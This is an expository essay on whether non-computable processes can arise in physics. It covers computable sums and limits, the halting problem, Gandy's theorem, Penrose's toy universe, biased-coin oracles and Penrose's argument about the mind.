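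This does not help, because a computable process can make an unprovable statement true. A Game of Life pattern that never dies out survives every step, and each step is computable. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) likewise takes Gödel's result to concern formal reasoning, whereas Penrose's singularity theorem concerns spacetime as physical theory models it. Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, accept that a complete algorithmic theory is impossible but object that Faizal and colleagues never explain what non-algorithmic understanding is or how it works. Physicists could accept that their theories leave some questions open.

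Redden argues that to show that no algorithm can simulate the universe, one would have to show that the universe must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. That is a much stronger requirement than the existence of undecidable questions about its future. Redden overreaches when he cites the Church-Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown such a process to be physically realisable, since the physical version of the thesis is exactly what is in dispute. He could have cited the more modest evidence that, according to Wolpert, nobody has ever proposed an experiment that would fully specify the initial state of a closed system and then measure a later property that is impossible to compute beforehand, even in theory.

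## Why does adding computable processes together not produce a non-computable one?

Most things in nature result from many processes at once. The height of the water at a harbour wall, for example, depends on tides, wind, currents and swell from distant storms. Any finite number of computable processes acting together produce a computable result, because their programs can serve as parts of one larger program. Infinitely many computable quantities can add up to a non-computable one, but only if no single program generates them all, or if no program can work out how many of them must be added to reach a given precision.

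### Finitely many processes

Suppose m quantities are computable. To find their sum to within ε, a new program runs each quantity's program with an allowed error of ε/m and adds the results. Even if all the errors go in the same direction, they total at most m × ε/m = ε. For 50 quantities and an allowed error of 0.01, each program must be accurate to 0.0002. The new program is finite, since it consists of m finite programs and a few extra lines. If the quantities change over time, it also reads the time and passes it to each of the m programs.

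Multiplication takes one more step, because an error in one factor matters more when the other factor is large. The program first finds a rough value for each factor. If both are smaller than 4 and the product must be correct to within 0.01, the program finds each factor to within 0.001, because each error then changes the product by about 0.004 at most. To divide by a number other than zero, the program refines its estimate of the divisor until it can rule out zero, and then works out how much accuracy it needs. In general, arithmetic on computable numbers gives computable numbers, and so does solving a polynomial equation with computable coefficients. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) credits this result to Henry Rice, who published it in 1954.

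When the output of one process is the input of another, their programs run in a chain. To find the square of a quantity near 10 to within 0.01, a program can use the quantity's value to within 0.0004, so it runs the quantity's program with that allowed error. In a longer chain, each program likewise determines how accurate the one before it has to be. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing stated the general rule that a computable function of a computable function is computable. He also stated that a function is computable if a computable rule gives each of its values from the one before. The second result covers feedback, because a program can treat two mechanisms that influence each other in steps as a pair and apply the rule for the pair repeatedly.

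A process can also switch between mechanisms, for example by following mechanism A in second n if n is prime and mechanism B otherwise. A program can compute this by testing whether n is prime and then running the program for A or B. The switching rule must be computable too. Suppose a lamp is on during second n if the nth program halts and off if it doesn't. The lamp does one of two trivial things each second, but its schedule is non-computable, because a full record of it would solve the halting problem.

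A single program can compute the result of combining any finite number of computable mechanisms by adding or multiplying their outputs, feeding them into each other, or switching between them by a computable rule, however complicated the result looks. The combined system may do things that none of its parts can, as when simple logic gates make up a universal computer, but its state at any given step is still computable.

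### Infinite sums

The proof for m quantities does not extend to infinitely many, because infinitely many terms cannot share an allowed error equally, and infinitely many separate programs do not fit into one finite program. The conclusion also fails, because every number between 0 and 1, including the non-computable ones, is an infinite sum of computable fractions, namely its first decimal digit divided by 10, its second divided by 100, and so on.

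An infinite sum is computable if a single program can approximate every term to any given accuracy and the sum converges effectively. Effective convergence means that a program can find, for any ε > 0, a number N such that the terms after the first N add up to less than ε. To compute the whole sum to within ε, a program first finds an N for which the remaining terms add up to less than ε/2. It then computes each of the first N terms to within ε/(2N) and adds them. The omitted terms contribute at most ε/2 to the total error, and so do the approximation errors in the first N terms combined.

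Turing used this result to prove that π and Euler's number e are computable. The series he used for π is 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), and its error is always smaller than the first term left out. An accuracy of 0.01 takes 200 terms, and an accuracy of one millionth takes two million. The series for e, which is 1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + …, reaches an accuracy of 0.01 after only five terms. Both series converge effectively, because effective convergence requires only a rule for the number of terms needed, even if that number is huge.

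The condition is easy to overlook, and Turing himself made a mistake about it when he stated that a power series with computable coefficients defines a computable function everywhere inside its interval of convergence. Avigad and Brattka point out that computable coefficients guarantee effective convergence on any closed interval inside the interval of convergence, but not on its whole interior.

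### A sum that only looks non-computable

Geroch and Hartle give two similar sums based on the halting problem, one computable and the other not. Program n is the nth pair in a fixed ordering of all pairs of a program and an input, and L(n) is the number of steps it takes before it halts. M is the sum of 3⁻ⁿ/L(n) over all n, where the term is zero if program n never halts.

M is computable even though no program can find L(n) for every n. A program that runs for a long time before halting contributes very little to M, so an approximation can ignore it. If the allowed error is 0.01, it is enough to run the first five programs for 100 steps each and count only those that have halted by then. The terms after the fifth add up to at most 3⁻⁶ + 3⁻⁷ + …, which is about 0.0021. Any of the five programs still running has an L(n) above 100, so together their missing terms come to less than 0.005. The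 total error is less than 0.0071.

For example, suppose programs 1, 3 and 5 halt after 4, 20 and 7 steps, and programs 2 and 4 are still running after 100 steps. The three known terms add up to 0.0858, and all the other programs can add at most 0.0033. M therefore lies between 0.0857 and 0.0891, whether or not programs 2 and 4 halt. The same method gives M to within any ε below 1 if we run the first N programs for at least 1/ε steps each, where N is large enough that 3ᴺ exceeds 1/ε.

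M meets both conditions for a computable sum, even though no program can print all its terms exactly. Printing them exactly would reveal which ones are zero, and so which programs never halt. Hertling and Janicki (2023), in *Nearly Computable Real Numbers*, prove the same point with a similar list of fractions, which one program can approximate to any accuracy but no program can write out exactly.

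A switch, however, can produce a non-computable pattern from the computable terms of M. If lamp n in a row lights up when the nth term is greater than zero, the lamps show which programs halt. The switching rule is non-computable because no program can always tell whether a computable quantity is exactly zero. Émile Borel noticed this difficulty in 1912, before anyone had precisely defined a program.

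Such lamps would need unlimited sensitivity. If program 1 halted after 10¹⁷ steps, the first term of M would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and lamp 1 would have to distinguish this from zero. Real switches have some tolerance. If a switch is allowed to go either way when the quantity is very close to the threshold, a program can always find a permitted setting.

### A sum that is non-computable

Geroch and Hartle's other number, K, is the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over all n for which program n halts. K differs from M only in that each halting program adds its full 3⁻ⁿ, however long it takes to halt.

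A program that computes K to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. If program 1 never halts, K is at most 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/6, and if it does halt, K is at least 1/3. An approximation to within 1/27 is enough to tell these cases apart. One can then subtract 1/3 if program 1 halts, and decide about program 2 in the same way from a closer approximation. For program n, an error of 3⁻ⁿ⁻² is small enough. Geroch and Hartle allow an error three times as large, which is slightly too much, but the proof works with the smaller error.

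Even so, a program can print an endless sequence of fractions that approach K from below. It runs the first ten programs for ten steps each and adds up the terms for those that have halted. It then does the same with the first 100 programs for 100 steps each, then the first 1,000 for 1,000 steps, and so on. Every program that halts is eventually counted, so the fractions rise towards K.

Nobody can tell from these fractions how close they are. Suppose again that program 1 halts after 10¹⁷ steps. To get the sixteenth fraction, the computer has to run 10¹⁶ programs for 10¹⁶ steps each, and the result is still too low by at least 1/3. The same late halt would change M by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

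A series of fractions approaching K from above would solve this problem. A program could print both series until they were less than ε apart, which would give K to within ε. But K is non-computable, so no program can print a series that approaches it from above. In general, as Hertling and Janicki note, a number is computable exactly when programs can approach it both from below and from above. Programs can approach K only from below because the halting problem is only semi-decidable.

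### Where the non-computability is

Turing remarked in 1936 that an increasing, bounded and computable sequence need not have a computable limit. Ernst Specker constructed the first example in 1949, and logicians now call such sequences Specker sequences. In the modern version that Avigad and Brattka describe, a program lists the members of a non-computable set, such as the set of halting programs, in the order it finds them. The computer runs more and more programs for more and more steps, and whenever it finds that program n has halted, it adds 2⁻ⁿ to a running total. If it first finds that program 3 halts, then 7, then 2, the sum begins 1/8 + 1/128 + 1/4.

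One program generates all these terms exactly, and their total never exceeds 1. But the sum does not converge effectively, which means that no program can compute, for every k, a number N such that the terms after the first N add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ. Program k's term is 2⁻ᵏ, so if program k were not among the first N on the list, it could never appear later. A program that computed N would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

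The terms of K can be added in either of two orders. In numerical order, the sum converges effectively, since the terms after the first N add up to at most half of 3⁻ᴺ. But no program can generate the list in this order, because that would require deciding which programs halt. If the terms are instead listed as a computer discovers them, a program can generate the list, but no computable rule gives how many terms are enough. Reordering the terms leaves the sum unchanged and moves the non-computability from the list to the rate of convergence. The addition is equally simple in both cases.

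Taking the differences between successive entries as terms turns any convergent sequence into an infinite sum. *A note on the finitization of Abelian and Tauberian theorems* (2019) does this with Specker sequences. The same question about rates of convergence therefore applies to infinite sums and to processes that settle towards a final value.

*Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) describes the lack of a computable rate as a matter of how predictable the convergence is, which has little to do with how slow it is. If a computable sequence of fractions decreases steadily to zero, a program can always find a rate, however slow the decrease, by searching for the first entry below each ε, since all later entries are smaller still.

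A sequence that can jump back up, by contrast, may have a computable limit but no computable rate of convergence. Suppose a computer prints 1/n when it discovers that program n halts, and 0 otherwise. Only finitely many entries can be larger than any given size, so the sequence converges to zero, which is computable. But a rule that computed, for each n, a point after which all entries stay below 1/n would also settle whether program n halts, so no computable rate exists. Effective convergence therefore guarantees a computable limit, but the converse is false.

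If a program generates the terms of a convergent sum and none of them is negative, the total is non-computable exactly when the sum has no computable rate of convergence. When the total is computable, another program can find how many terms a given accuracy requires by calculating the total to high precision and waiting until the running sum gets close enough to it. The running sum never falls, so it stays close. Hertling and Janicki prove that every computable sequence that never decreases and has a computable limit converges at a computable rate.

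Knowing how quickly successive corrections shrink is not always enough to bound their total. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the terms shrink at a known rate, but the sum grows without limit. *Nearly Computable Numbers with Additional Properties* (Hertling and Janicki, 2026) studies a subtler case. A number is nearly computable if it has a computable sequence of approximations for which, on every sampling schedule a program can produce, the differences between successive samples shrink at a computable rate. One such schedule samples the sequence after 10 terms, 100 terms, 1,000 terms and so on. Every computable number is nearly computable, but some nearly computable numbers are non-computable, so even this much regularity in the corrections does not guarantee a computable bound on the error that remains.

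### Endlessly many wheels

A list of regular mechanisms can have a non-computable long-run average even when one program describes them all. *Local stability of ergodic averages* proves this by dividing an interval into infinitely many pieces and rotating each by its own fixed amount. A simplified version has an endless row of wheels, each with a mark that starts on its left side. At every step, wheel n turns through 1/2ʲ of a full turn if program n halts after j steps, and stays still if program n never halts.

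A program can find the position of any wheel at any time to any precision. If program n has not halted after many steps, wheel n turns so slowly, if at all, that treating it as still causes almost no error. In the long run, however, the mark on a turning wheel spends half its time on the left, no matter how slowly the wheel turns, while the mark on a still wheel spends all its time there. If wheel n has weight 1/2ⁿ, the weighted average of these fractions over all the wheels is non-computable, because one could work out from its digits which wheels ever move.

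Any one wheel has a computable average, either 1/2 or 1, and so does any finite set of wheels. The non-computable average requires both infinitely many wheels and infinitely long observation. The paper also proves that a system always has a computable rate of convergence if it is ergodic, meaning that it does not split into separate parts that never mix. The row of wheels splits into infinitely many of these parts, and each stores the answer to one case of the halting problem.

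### When an ingredient is non-computable

Adding a computable number c to K gives a non-computable number, because if c + K were computable, a program could subtract c and get K. Multiplying K by any computable number other than zero also gives a non-computable number, because otherwise a program could divide to get K.

If the sum of finitely many quantities is non-computable, at least one of those quantities must be non-computable. So if someone found a non-computable process made of finitely many parts combined by computable rules, they could ask which part was responsible. The number of parts and the complexity of their arrangement would not explain why the process was non-computable.

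Two non-computable numbers can also have a computable sum. Let K′ be the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over all the programs that never halt. K′ is non-computable for the same reason as K. But every program either halts or doesn't, so K + K′ is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, which is 1/2. Someone who could observe only this total couldn't tell from it that K and K′ are non-computable.

The sum of two non-computable numbers K and w is computable only if w equals some computable number minus K. There are only countably many such values, so a w picked at random from a continuum would have probability zero of being one of them. Two unrelated non-computable processes would therefore almost never cancel by accident, although two aspects of the same process might.

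Subtraction can also cancel the algorithmic randomness of two numbers without making the result computable. In their 2026 paper, Hertling and Janicki construct a nearly computable number that is the difference of two numbers that programs can approach from below. In every such pair with this difference, both numbers are algorithmically random. The difference is non-computable, but it is not algorithmically random, because Hertling and Janicki showed in their 2023 paper that no nearly computable number is.

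### Irregular signals as sums of regular ones

Scientists often model an irregular signal as a sum of regular waves. To predict tides, for example, forecasters add a few dozen waves with periods set by the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. If each wave has a computable height, period and starting point, the sum is computable at every computable time. This is true even if the sum never repeats, as with two waves whose periods are in the ratio 1 to √2.

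Engineers have a similar result for sampled signals. *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (2022) defines an elementary computable signal as a sum of finitely many copies of a standard pulse, each multiplied by a computable number. Adding finitely many of these signals gives another one. A model with a million waves or pulses may take far longer to run than one with two, but it is still computable.

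The model could have a non-computable ingredient, such as a wave whose height is K metres. The signal would then be non-computable because of that height, not because of the superposition. If someone had set the height in advance, or if it were an accident of how the signal began, it would be no more informative about the laws of nature than the pebble's distance from the edge of the table.

The two conditions for infinite sums also apply to infinitely many waves. Suppose one program gives the height, period and starting point of every wave, and the height of wave n is at most 1/2ⁿ metres. The waves after the seventh then add up to less than a centimetre at any moment, and a similar cutoff can be calculated for any other precision, so the signal is computable. The signal could be non-computable only if no program generates the list of waves, or if the combined effect of the later waves shrinks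 at no computable rate, as can happen in certain solutions of the wave equation. Even when a program lists the terms, as it does for K in order of discovery, a device that adds them one at a time would have to finish infinitely many additions to produce the exact total.

A good fit to data can't show which of these cases applies. A constant plus about 500 regular waves can match any thousand evenly spaced readings exactly. The fitted waves are computable because the record is finite, even if the readings are the first thousand entries of a non-computable sequence.

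## What would a non-computable law of nature look like?

Combining finitely many computable mechanisms by computable rules never gives a non-computable process, so a non-computable law would need a non-computable ingredient. A law that allows only finitely many states is always computable. So is a fixed law under which each small region has finitely many states and responds only to its neighbours, provided the starting state is computable. Outside these limits, it is easy to write down a non-computable law. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose described a deterministic one that can be stated in two sentences, and a single constant whose digits no algorithm can generate would also make a law non-computable.

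### Finite systems and local rules

Suppose a closed system has N possible states and its present state fixes the next one. Within N steps it must return to an earlier state, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. A finite table of the states up to the end of the first cycle is therefore enough to find the state after any number of steps. A system of 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so its cycle could outlast any observer and its table could be too long to write down, but computability only requires that the table exist.

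This argument works only if the present state alone determines the next one. The lamp that is on during second n if the nth program halts has only two states, but its next state also depends on the time, so the argument does not apply to it.

An infinite space has infinitely many possible states, so its history may never repeat. That history is still computable if the law is local. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so a table with 2⁹ = 512 lines contains the whole law. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell's state after 100 steps depends only on the starting states of the 201 × 201 block of cells centred on it. If a program can supply the starting state of any cell, another program can compute the state of any cell at any later step.

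In *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, Arrighi and Dowek (2011) turn this argument into a theorem about three-dimensional space. They assume that the law is the same everywhere and at all times, that a finite region has finitely many states, and that influence travels at a limited speed. They also assume that everything outside some finite region starts blank, and that blank regions stay blank until something reaches them. They divide space into cubes. If influence travels at most one cube's width per time step, a cube's next state depends only on the 27 cubes in the 3 × 3 × 3 block centered on it. With two states per cube, the law is a table with 2²⁷ (about 134 million) rows.

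The theorem needs all five assumptions. Arrighi and Dowek drop each one in turn and find a non-computable law that satisfies the other four:

| Assumption dropped | A law that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Same law everywhere | Cell number i flips only if program i halts |
| Same law at all times | Every cell flips at step i only if program i halts |
| Finitely many states per region | One cell holds any whole number and changes it by a non-computable rule |
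| Limited speed of influence | A cell at the end of a row of i ones flips only if program i halts |
| Blank surroundings at the start | The starting pattern already lists which programs halt |

These laws are artificial, but none of them contradicts itself. The non-computable ingredient is in the law itself in the first four and in the starting state in the last, as with the pebble on the table.

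### Gandy's theorem

Arrighi and Dowek adapted their theorem from one that Robin Gandy proved in 1980. Gandy wanted to cover machines of any shape, including ones whose parts move and rearrange themselves, so he did not assume a fixed grid of cells. He stated four principles. First, a machine has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that takes each state to the next. Second, each state consists of parts, which may consist of smaller parts, up to a limited number of levels. Third, the basic parts come in a limited number of types, and they fit together in only one way. Fourth, each part of the next state depends only on a limited portion of the present one.

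Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a machine satisfying these principles can. This holds however many parts of the machine work at once, even if several of them write on the same stretch of tape. He also claimed that every discrete, deterministic mechanical device satisfies the principles. This claim is about physics, and he did not prove it. He based the fourth principle on the physical assumptions that parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that no signal travels faster than light.

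Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, accept the theorem but reject the second claim. Gandy himself regretted that the fourth principle fails in Newtonian mechanics, where a rigid rod can be any length and a messenger can travel at any speed. Copeland and Shagrir also describe ideal machines that finish infinitely many steps in finite time, including a pair of computers in a suitably curved spacetime. The final state of such a machine has no state immediately before it, so Gandy's rule for getting from one state to the next cannot produce it, even though the starting state determines it.

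Another of Copeland and Shagrir's examples uses two simple machines that share a tape, and it needs neither unlimited speed nor infinitely many steps. One machine prints only 1s and the other prints only 0s, each in the next empty square. Between the first machine's ith 1 and its next, the second prints a 0 if program i halts and nothing otherwise, so the tape records the answers to the halting problem. Copeland and Shagrir ask us to imagine a universe where the machines have this timing as a brute fact, perhaps because time runs differently in different places. Such a universe would be discrete and deterministic.

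In *Practical Intractability*, Nayebi (2012) defends Gandy's principles by arguing that they agree with relativity and quantum mechanics, while Newtonian mechanics fails at high speeds and small scales. He also argues that machines with infinities built into them cannot exist. These arguments are effective against the rigid rods but less effective against the two printers, which do only a finite amount in any finite time and differ from ordinary machines only in the law that sets their timing. Nayebi could reply that nobody has explained what would produce the timing, but any fundamental law is unexplained in that sense.

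Gandy noted that weakening almost any of his principles would let some machine compute every function on the whole numbers, and he seems to have thought this absurd. Copeland and Shagrir don't think it is absurd, because every function is computable with some set of resources. Which resources nature provides is an empirical question, and they regard it as open.

### Quantum theory

Quantum theory contradicts the assumption that a finite region has finitely many states, because even the simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a continuum of them. Each state combines two basic states with weights, called amplitudes, that determine the probabilities of the two possible measurement results.

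The basic postulates of quantum theory do not rule out non-computable laws either. They require only that an isolated system change unitarily, meaning reversibly and without altering the total probability. In 1997 Michael Nielsen pointed out that this permits an operation that reads a number i and flips a bit if program i halts. Doing it twice restores the bit, so the operation is reversible. A physical system that performed it would solve the halting problem in a single step.

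Arrighi and Dowek show that limits on space and information exclude this operation. They assume that measurements of a finite region have finitely many possible results, rather than that the region has finitely many states. They also replace the speed limit on influence with a speed limit on what measurements in a region can reveal. Entangled particles don't violate this limit, because nobody can use them alone to send a message. Together with unitarity and the remaining assumptions, these limits imply that one small operation, repeated everywhere, produces the whole change from one step to the next. A finite matrix describes this small operation, and a program can apply it.

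The program can do this only if it can compute the numbers in the matrix. Arrighi and Dowek therefore assume that all amplitudes come from a limited family of computable numbers, the fractions extended with a few numbers such as √2. Without this assumption the theorem fails, because an experimenter could approximate a non-computable number in the matrix by repeating a measurement many times. The classical theorem derives computability from finiteness, locality and uniformity, but the quantum version also requires the constants in the law to be computable.

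The theorem also fails if the basic steps are random instead of unitary. Suppose that two cells i places apart each produce a fair random bit, and that the bits are correlated only if program i halts. Neither cell can send a signal to the other, but comparing their bits over many runs would reveal whether program i halts.

### How much information fits in a region?

The usual physical reason to think a finite region holds finite information is a limit that Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A system with total energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits.

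Bekenstein's argument used black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Entropy measures how many microscopic states are compatible with what an outside observer can see. When a box falls into a black hole, the box's entropy disappears from view, but the black hole's surface grows by an amount that depends on the box's energy and size. If the box held too much entropy, this growth would not make up for the loss and total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

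Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak report a suggestion by Gerard 't Hooft and others that the universe is like a hologram that arises from digital information on a two-dimensional surface. 't Hooft has also said he likes to think of the universe as something like the Game of Life. If that comparison were exact and the starting state were computable, the law would fit in a finite table and the universe would be computable.

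The Bekenstein bound alone does not show this. It limits how many states of a region an ideal measurement could distinguish, which supports Arrighi and Dowek's assumption about measurement results. It does not limit the precision of amplitudes or of the constants in the laws, or imply that the laws are the same at all places and times. The bound comes from a theoretical argument about black holes, and no experiment has tested it directly.

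A continuous process can also be computable. Szudzik (2012), in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, gives the example of a particle that moves in a straight line at three metres per second. If nature is continuous, the finite-table argument does not apply, but nature could still be computable.

### Penrose's toy universe

Penrose invented a universe that is deterministic but non-computable. A physics forum post by klen, *computability in classical physics*, recounts the version in Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In that version, the state of the universe is a pair of whole numbers (m, n). The next state is (m + 1, n) if a certain universal program halts on the input m, and (n + 1, m) if it does not.

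In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose replaced halting with a question about shapes. A polyomino is a shape made of equal squares joined along their edges, like a domino or the pieces in Tetris. A set of polyominoes tiles the plane if copies of its shapes can cover an infinite flat surface without gaps or overlaps. The finite sets of polyominoes can be listed as S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. The state of Penrose's toy universe is a pair of these sets, (S_q, S_r). If S_q tiles the plane, the next state is (S_{q+1}, S_r). If it does not, the next state is (S_r, S_{q+1}).

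The list begins with the empty set, S₀, and the set containing only a single square, S₁. The universe starts at (S₀, S₀). The empty set cannot cover anything, so the next two states are (S₀, S₁) and (S₁, S₁). A single square tiles the plane, so the universe then moves to (S₂, S₁). Some later sets cannot tile the plane for simple reasons. For example, seven squares can surround an empty one, and a set with only this shape cannot tile the plane because no copy fits into the hole.

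The state works like two counters moving through the list, one in first place and one in second. Only the counter in first place moves, one set at a time, and when it leaves a set that does not tile the plane, the counters swap places. At least one counter goes on forever, so every set eventually comes up in first place. When S_q first comes up there, the other counter has not yet passed q, so the next state depends on whether S_q tiles the plane. We could therefore use a program that gave the state at every step to work out whether each set tiles the plane. No program can determine this for every set, so this universe is non-computable.

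Mathematicians once had reason to hope that such a program existed. If a set of tiles cannot cover the plane, there is some finite square it cannot cover, and a program can discover this by trying every arrangement. If a set can cover the plane in a repeating pattern, a program can find the block that repeats. In 1961 Hao Wang conjectured that every set that can cover the plane can do so in a repeating pattern. If he were right, running both searches side by side would always give an answer. His student Robert Berger refuted the conjecture in 1966 with a set of about 20,000 tiles that cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern. Much smaller sets do the same, including a set of polyominoes that Penrose announced in 1994, according to Wolfram Science's *Polyominoes*.

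Berger also proved that no program can decide the question for every set, by translating Turing machines into tiles. His tiles are squares with coloured edges, and edges that touch must have the same colour. One row of tiles represents a machine's tape at one moment, and the row above represents it one step later. The colours carry the symbols, the head's position and the machine's state from row to row. No tile fits above a machine that has halted, so the rows can continue forever only if the machine never halts. Much of the difficulty is in ensuring that every tiling contains the start of a run, since otherwise the tiles could cover the plane without representing one. In 1970 Solomon Golomb extended the result to polyominoes by replacing the colours with matching bumps and dents.

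Penrose's universe shows that a law can be deterministic and easy to state without being computable, even when each state has a finite description. Gandy's theorem does not apply to this universe because its state can hold an unlimited amount of information and the rule depends on all of it at once. The rule also has no mechanism, since it depends on a fact about an infinite plane and the universe contains no plane.

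### A constant that no program can compute

A law could also be non-computable because it contains a non-computable number. In *Using biased coins as oracles*, Ord and Kieu imagine a coin that lands heads with probability p. They show that the binary digits of p can encode the answers to any family of yes-or-no questions. For the halting problem, the nth digit is 1 if the nth program halts, which makes p a binary version of Geroch and Hartle's number K. Tossing the coin many times and counting the heads gives an approximation of p.

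Each extra binary digit of p takes four times as many tosses. After N tosses, the variance of the fraction of heads is p(1 − p)/N, which is at most 1/(4N). Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the chance of an error of 2⁻ⁿ or more is at most 4ⁿ/(4N). With N = 4ⁿ tosses, the fraction is therefore within 2⁻ⁿ of p with probability at least 3/4. Ten binary digits take about a million tosses and fifty take about 10³⁰. At a billion tosses per second, the first experiment would last a millisecond and the second about 3,000 times the age of the universe.

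Even an accurate estimate of p can have the wrong digits. For example, the binary numbers 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 differ by less than 0.01, but every digit after the point is different. Ord and Kieu solve this by tossing the coin until the reliable digits after the one they want include both a 0 and a 1, since a small error then cannot change the earlier digits. This eventually happens with probability one, because if the digits of p ended in an endless run of 0s or 1s, p would be a fraction and hence computable.

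Chaitin's number Ω stores the same information more compactly. It is the probability that a universal computer halts when fair coin tosses supply its program. The first n digits of Ω determine which programs of up to n digits halt, whereas n digits of Ord and Kieu's p cover only n programs. But the time needed to extract the answers from Ω grows faster than any computable function of n. Calude, Campbell and colleagues suggest in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that Ω would be a constant of the universe if a mathematical scheme fixed all of history. They admit that its value depends on the choice of universal computer, which makes it a poor candidate unless some law of physics picks one out.

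It also matters where the bias comes from. A bias chosen at random would almost certainly be non-computable, like the pebble's position, and Ord and Kieu point out that a qubit can behave like a coin with any bias. A measured qubit cannot be tossed again, but measuring new qubits whose biases vary around a fixed mean reveals that mean. Ord and Kieu think it would take an independent physical principle to make every such mean computable. They may be right, but a mean that depends on how someone built the apparatus is like the ratio of the two calibrated rods. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) likewise studies what coins with well-chosen biases could compute, but not which biases physical processes can have.

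A constant of nature would avoid this problem, because it would be a measurable number in Geroch and Hartle's sense. For example, about 17.8% of tau leptons, which are heavy relatives of the electron, decay into an electron and two neutrinos. All tau leptons are alike, so each has the same probability of decaying this way, and nobody chose that probability. Physicists know it to about eleven binary digits. Nothing suggests that the later digits encode the halting problem, and even if they were non-computable, they might be of no use to a hypercomputer.

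### Why Penrose expects such a law

Penrose thinks the real universe probably has a non-computable law, although not one like his toy universe's. Penrose (2012) argues in *Foreword to A Computable Universe* that mathematicians can understand things that no computation can establish. Because their brains obey the laws of physics, he concludes that those laws must include something non-computable. He thinks the known equations are essentially computable, so he looks for the non-computable part in undiscovered physics.

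The argument about mathematicians is similar to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program A captures every method by which mathematicians can establish that a computation never stops. Given two numbers q and n, A stops only if computation q never stops on input n. When q and n are equal, A depends on just one number, so it is one of the numbered computations, say computation k. If computation k stopped on input k, this would establish that the same run never stops, which is a contradiction. So it never stops. Mathematicians can know this by following the reasoning, but A cannot establish it, so A does not capture everything they can know.

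In *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, Stapp objects to Penrose's assumption of a single program A. If the brain is computable, each piece of mathematical knowledge comes from some computation, but it does not follow that one finite rule leads from every question to the computation that answers it. Stapp thinks Penrose has to prove that such a rule exists. This objection seems weak if one fixed program can simulate a mathematician, because A could then give the simulated mathematician the question and wait for an answer.

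Stapp's other objection is better. He describes a brain that handles only numbers up to some limit and abandons any calculation that takes too long. The argument does not apply to this brain because it needs A to work for every whole number. The Bekenstein bound leads to the same conclusion, because it limits a brain to a finite number of distinguishable states. A brain can answer only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and a finite table can reproduce all the answers. Penrose therefore has to argue about an ideal mathematician with unlimited time and memory, but facts about such a mathematician do not directly show what physical brains contain.

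Penrose discusses three other objections. The first is that mathematicians make mistakes. He replies that they can correct them and that what matters is the ideal they aim for. The second is that the program in our heads may be too complicated to analyse, which he considers irrelevant to what is possible in principle. The third is that we do not know which program it is. This was Gödel's own reservation, and Penrose finds it the most serious. He replies that natural selection could hardly have produced a program with so much mathematical power, since advanced mathematics was useless to our ancestors. But evolution could have favoured general abilities to reason and use language, which people later applied to mathematics. And without knowing that A is correct, a mathematician can conclude only that if A is correct, then computation k never stops on input k, which a computer can also prove.

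Penrose's argument against computable accounts of mathematical understanding may also rule out some non-computable ones. He acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, and to machines with more powerful oracles. A non-computable law that only provided such an oracle would therefore not explain mathematical understanding as he conceives it. He concludes that the missing physics must be very subtle and that it is hard to imagine how a theory could include it.

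In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose also argued that if a computable scheme fixed all of history, a person could in principle calculate what they were about to do and then do something else. Calude and colleagues reply that a computer cannot always predict itself in time. If a universal computer could get any program's output faster than the program does, it could also get that output faster than its own fastest method, which is impossible. The universe could therefore be computable even if no one could calculate their next action before performing it.

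The physical part of Penrose's proposal concerns quantum measurement. Between measurements, a quantum state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, but a measurement seems to make it jump to one of several possible results. Penrose thinks gravity causes these jumps. When an object is in a superposition of two positions, he expects the superposition to last roughly ħ/E_G, where E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two distributions of mass. For the superposition to last a tenth of a second, E_G must be about 10⁻³³ joules. In most matter, the result of the jump would appear random. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that in the brain, protein tubes inside neurons keep superpositions intact long enough for a non-computable rule to determine the result.

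Many physicists doubt that the brain could do this. In 2000 Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Penrose replied that cells are more sophisticated than the models behind such estimates, and cited preliminary experiments on the protein tubes. An underground experiment in Italy, published in 2021, ruled out the simplest version of gravity-induced collapse because it found no sign of the radiation that version predicts. But evidence for another version would not show that nature is non-computable, because the formula for the timing of collapse is computable and Penrose has not specified a rule for choosing the results. Szudzik noted in 2012 that efforts to find experimental evidence for a non-computable universe had not succeeded.

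### A checklist for candidates

Anyone who proposes a non-computable law of nature should be able to supply the following:

- An endless family of questions with definite answers, such as the digits of a constant or the successor of every possible state. Penrose's toy universe has one, but his account of the brain does not yet.
- A proof that no single program answers them all. For the toy universe and the biased coin, the proof is that such a program would solve the halting problem. It is not enough that nobody has found a program.
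- The place where the law escapes the finite-table argument. It might allow unlimited information in a region or unlimited speed, vary from place to place or over time in a non-computable way, contain a non-computable constant, or involve quantities that vary continuously.
- A reason to think that the non-computability comes from the law. Someone who starts with unprepared materials and follows finite instructions should get the same answers.
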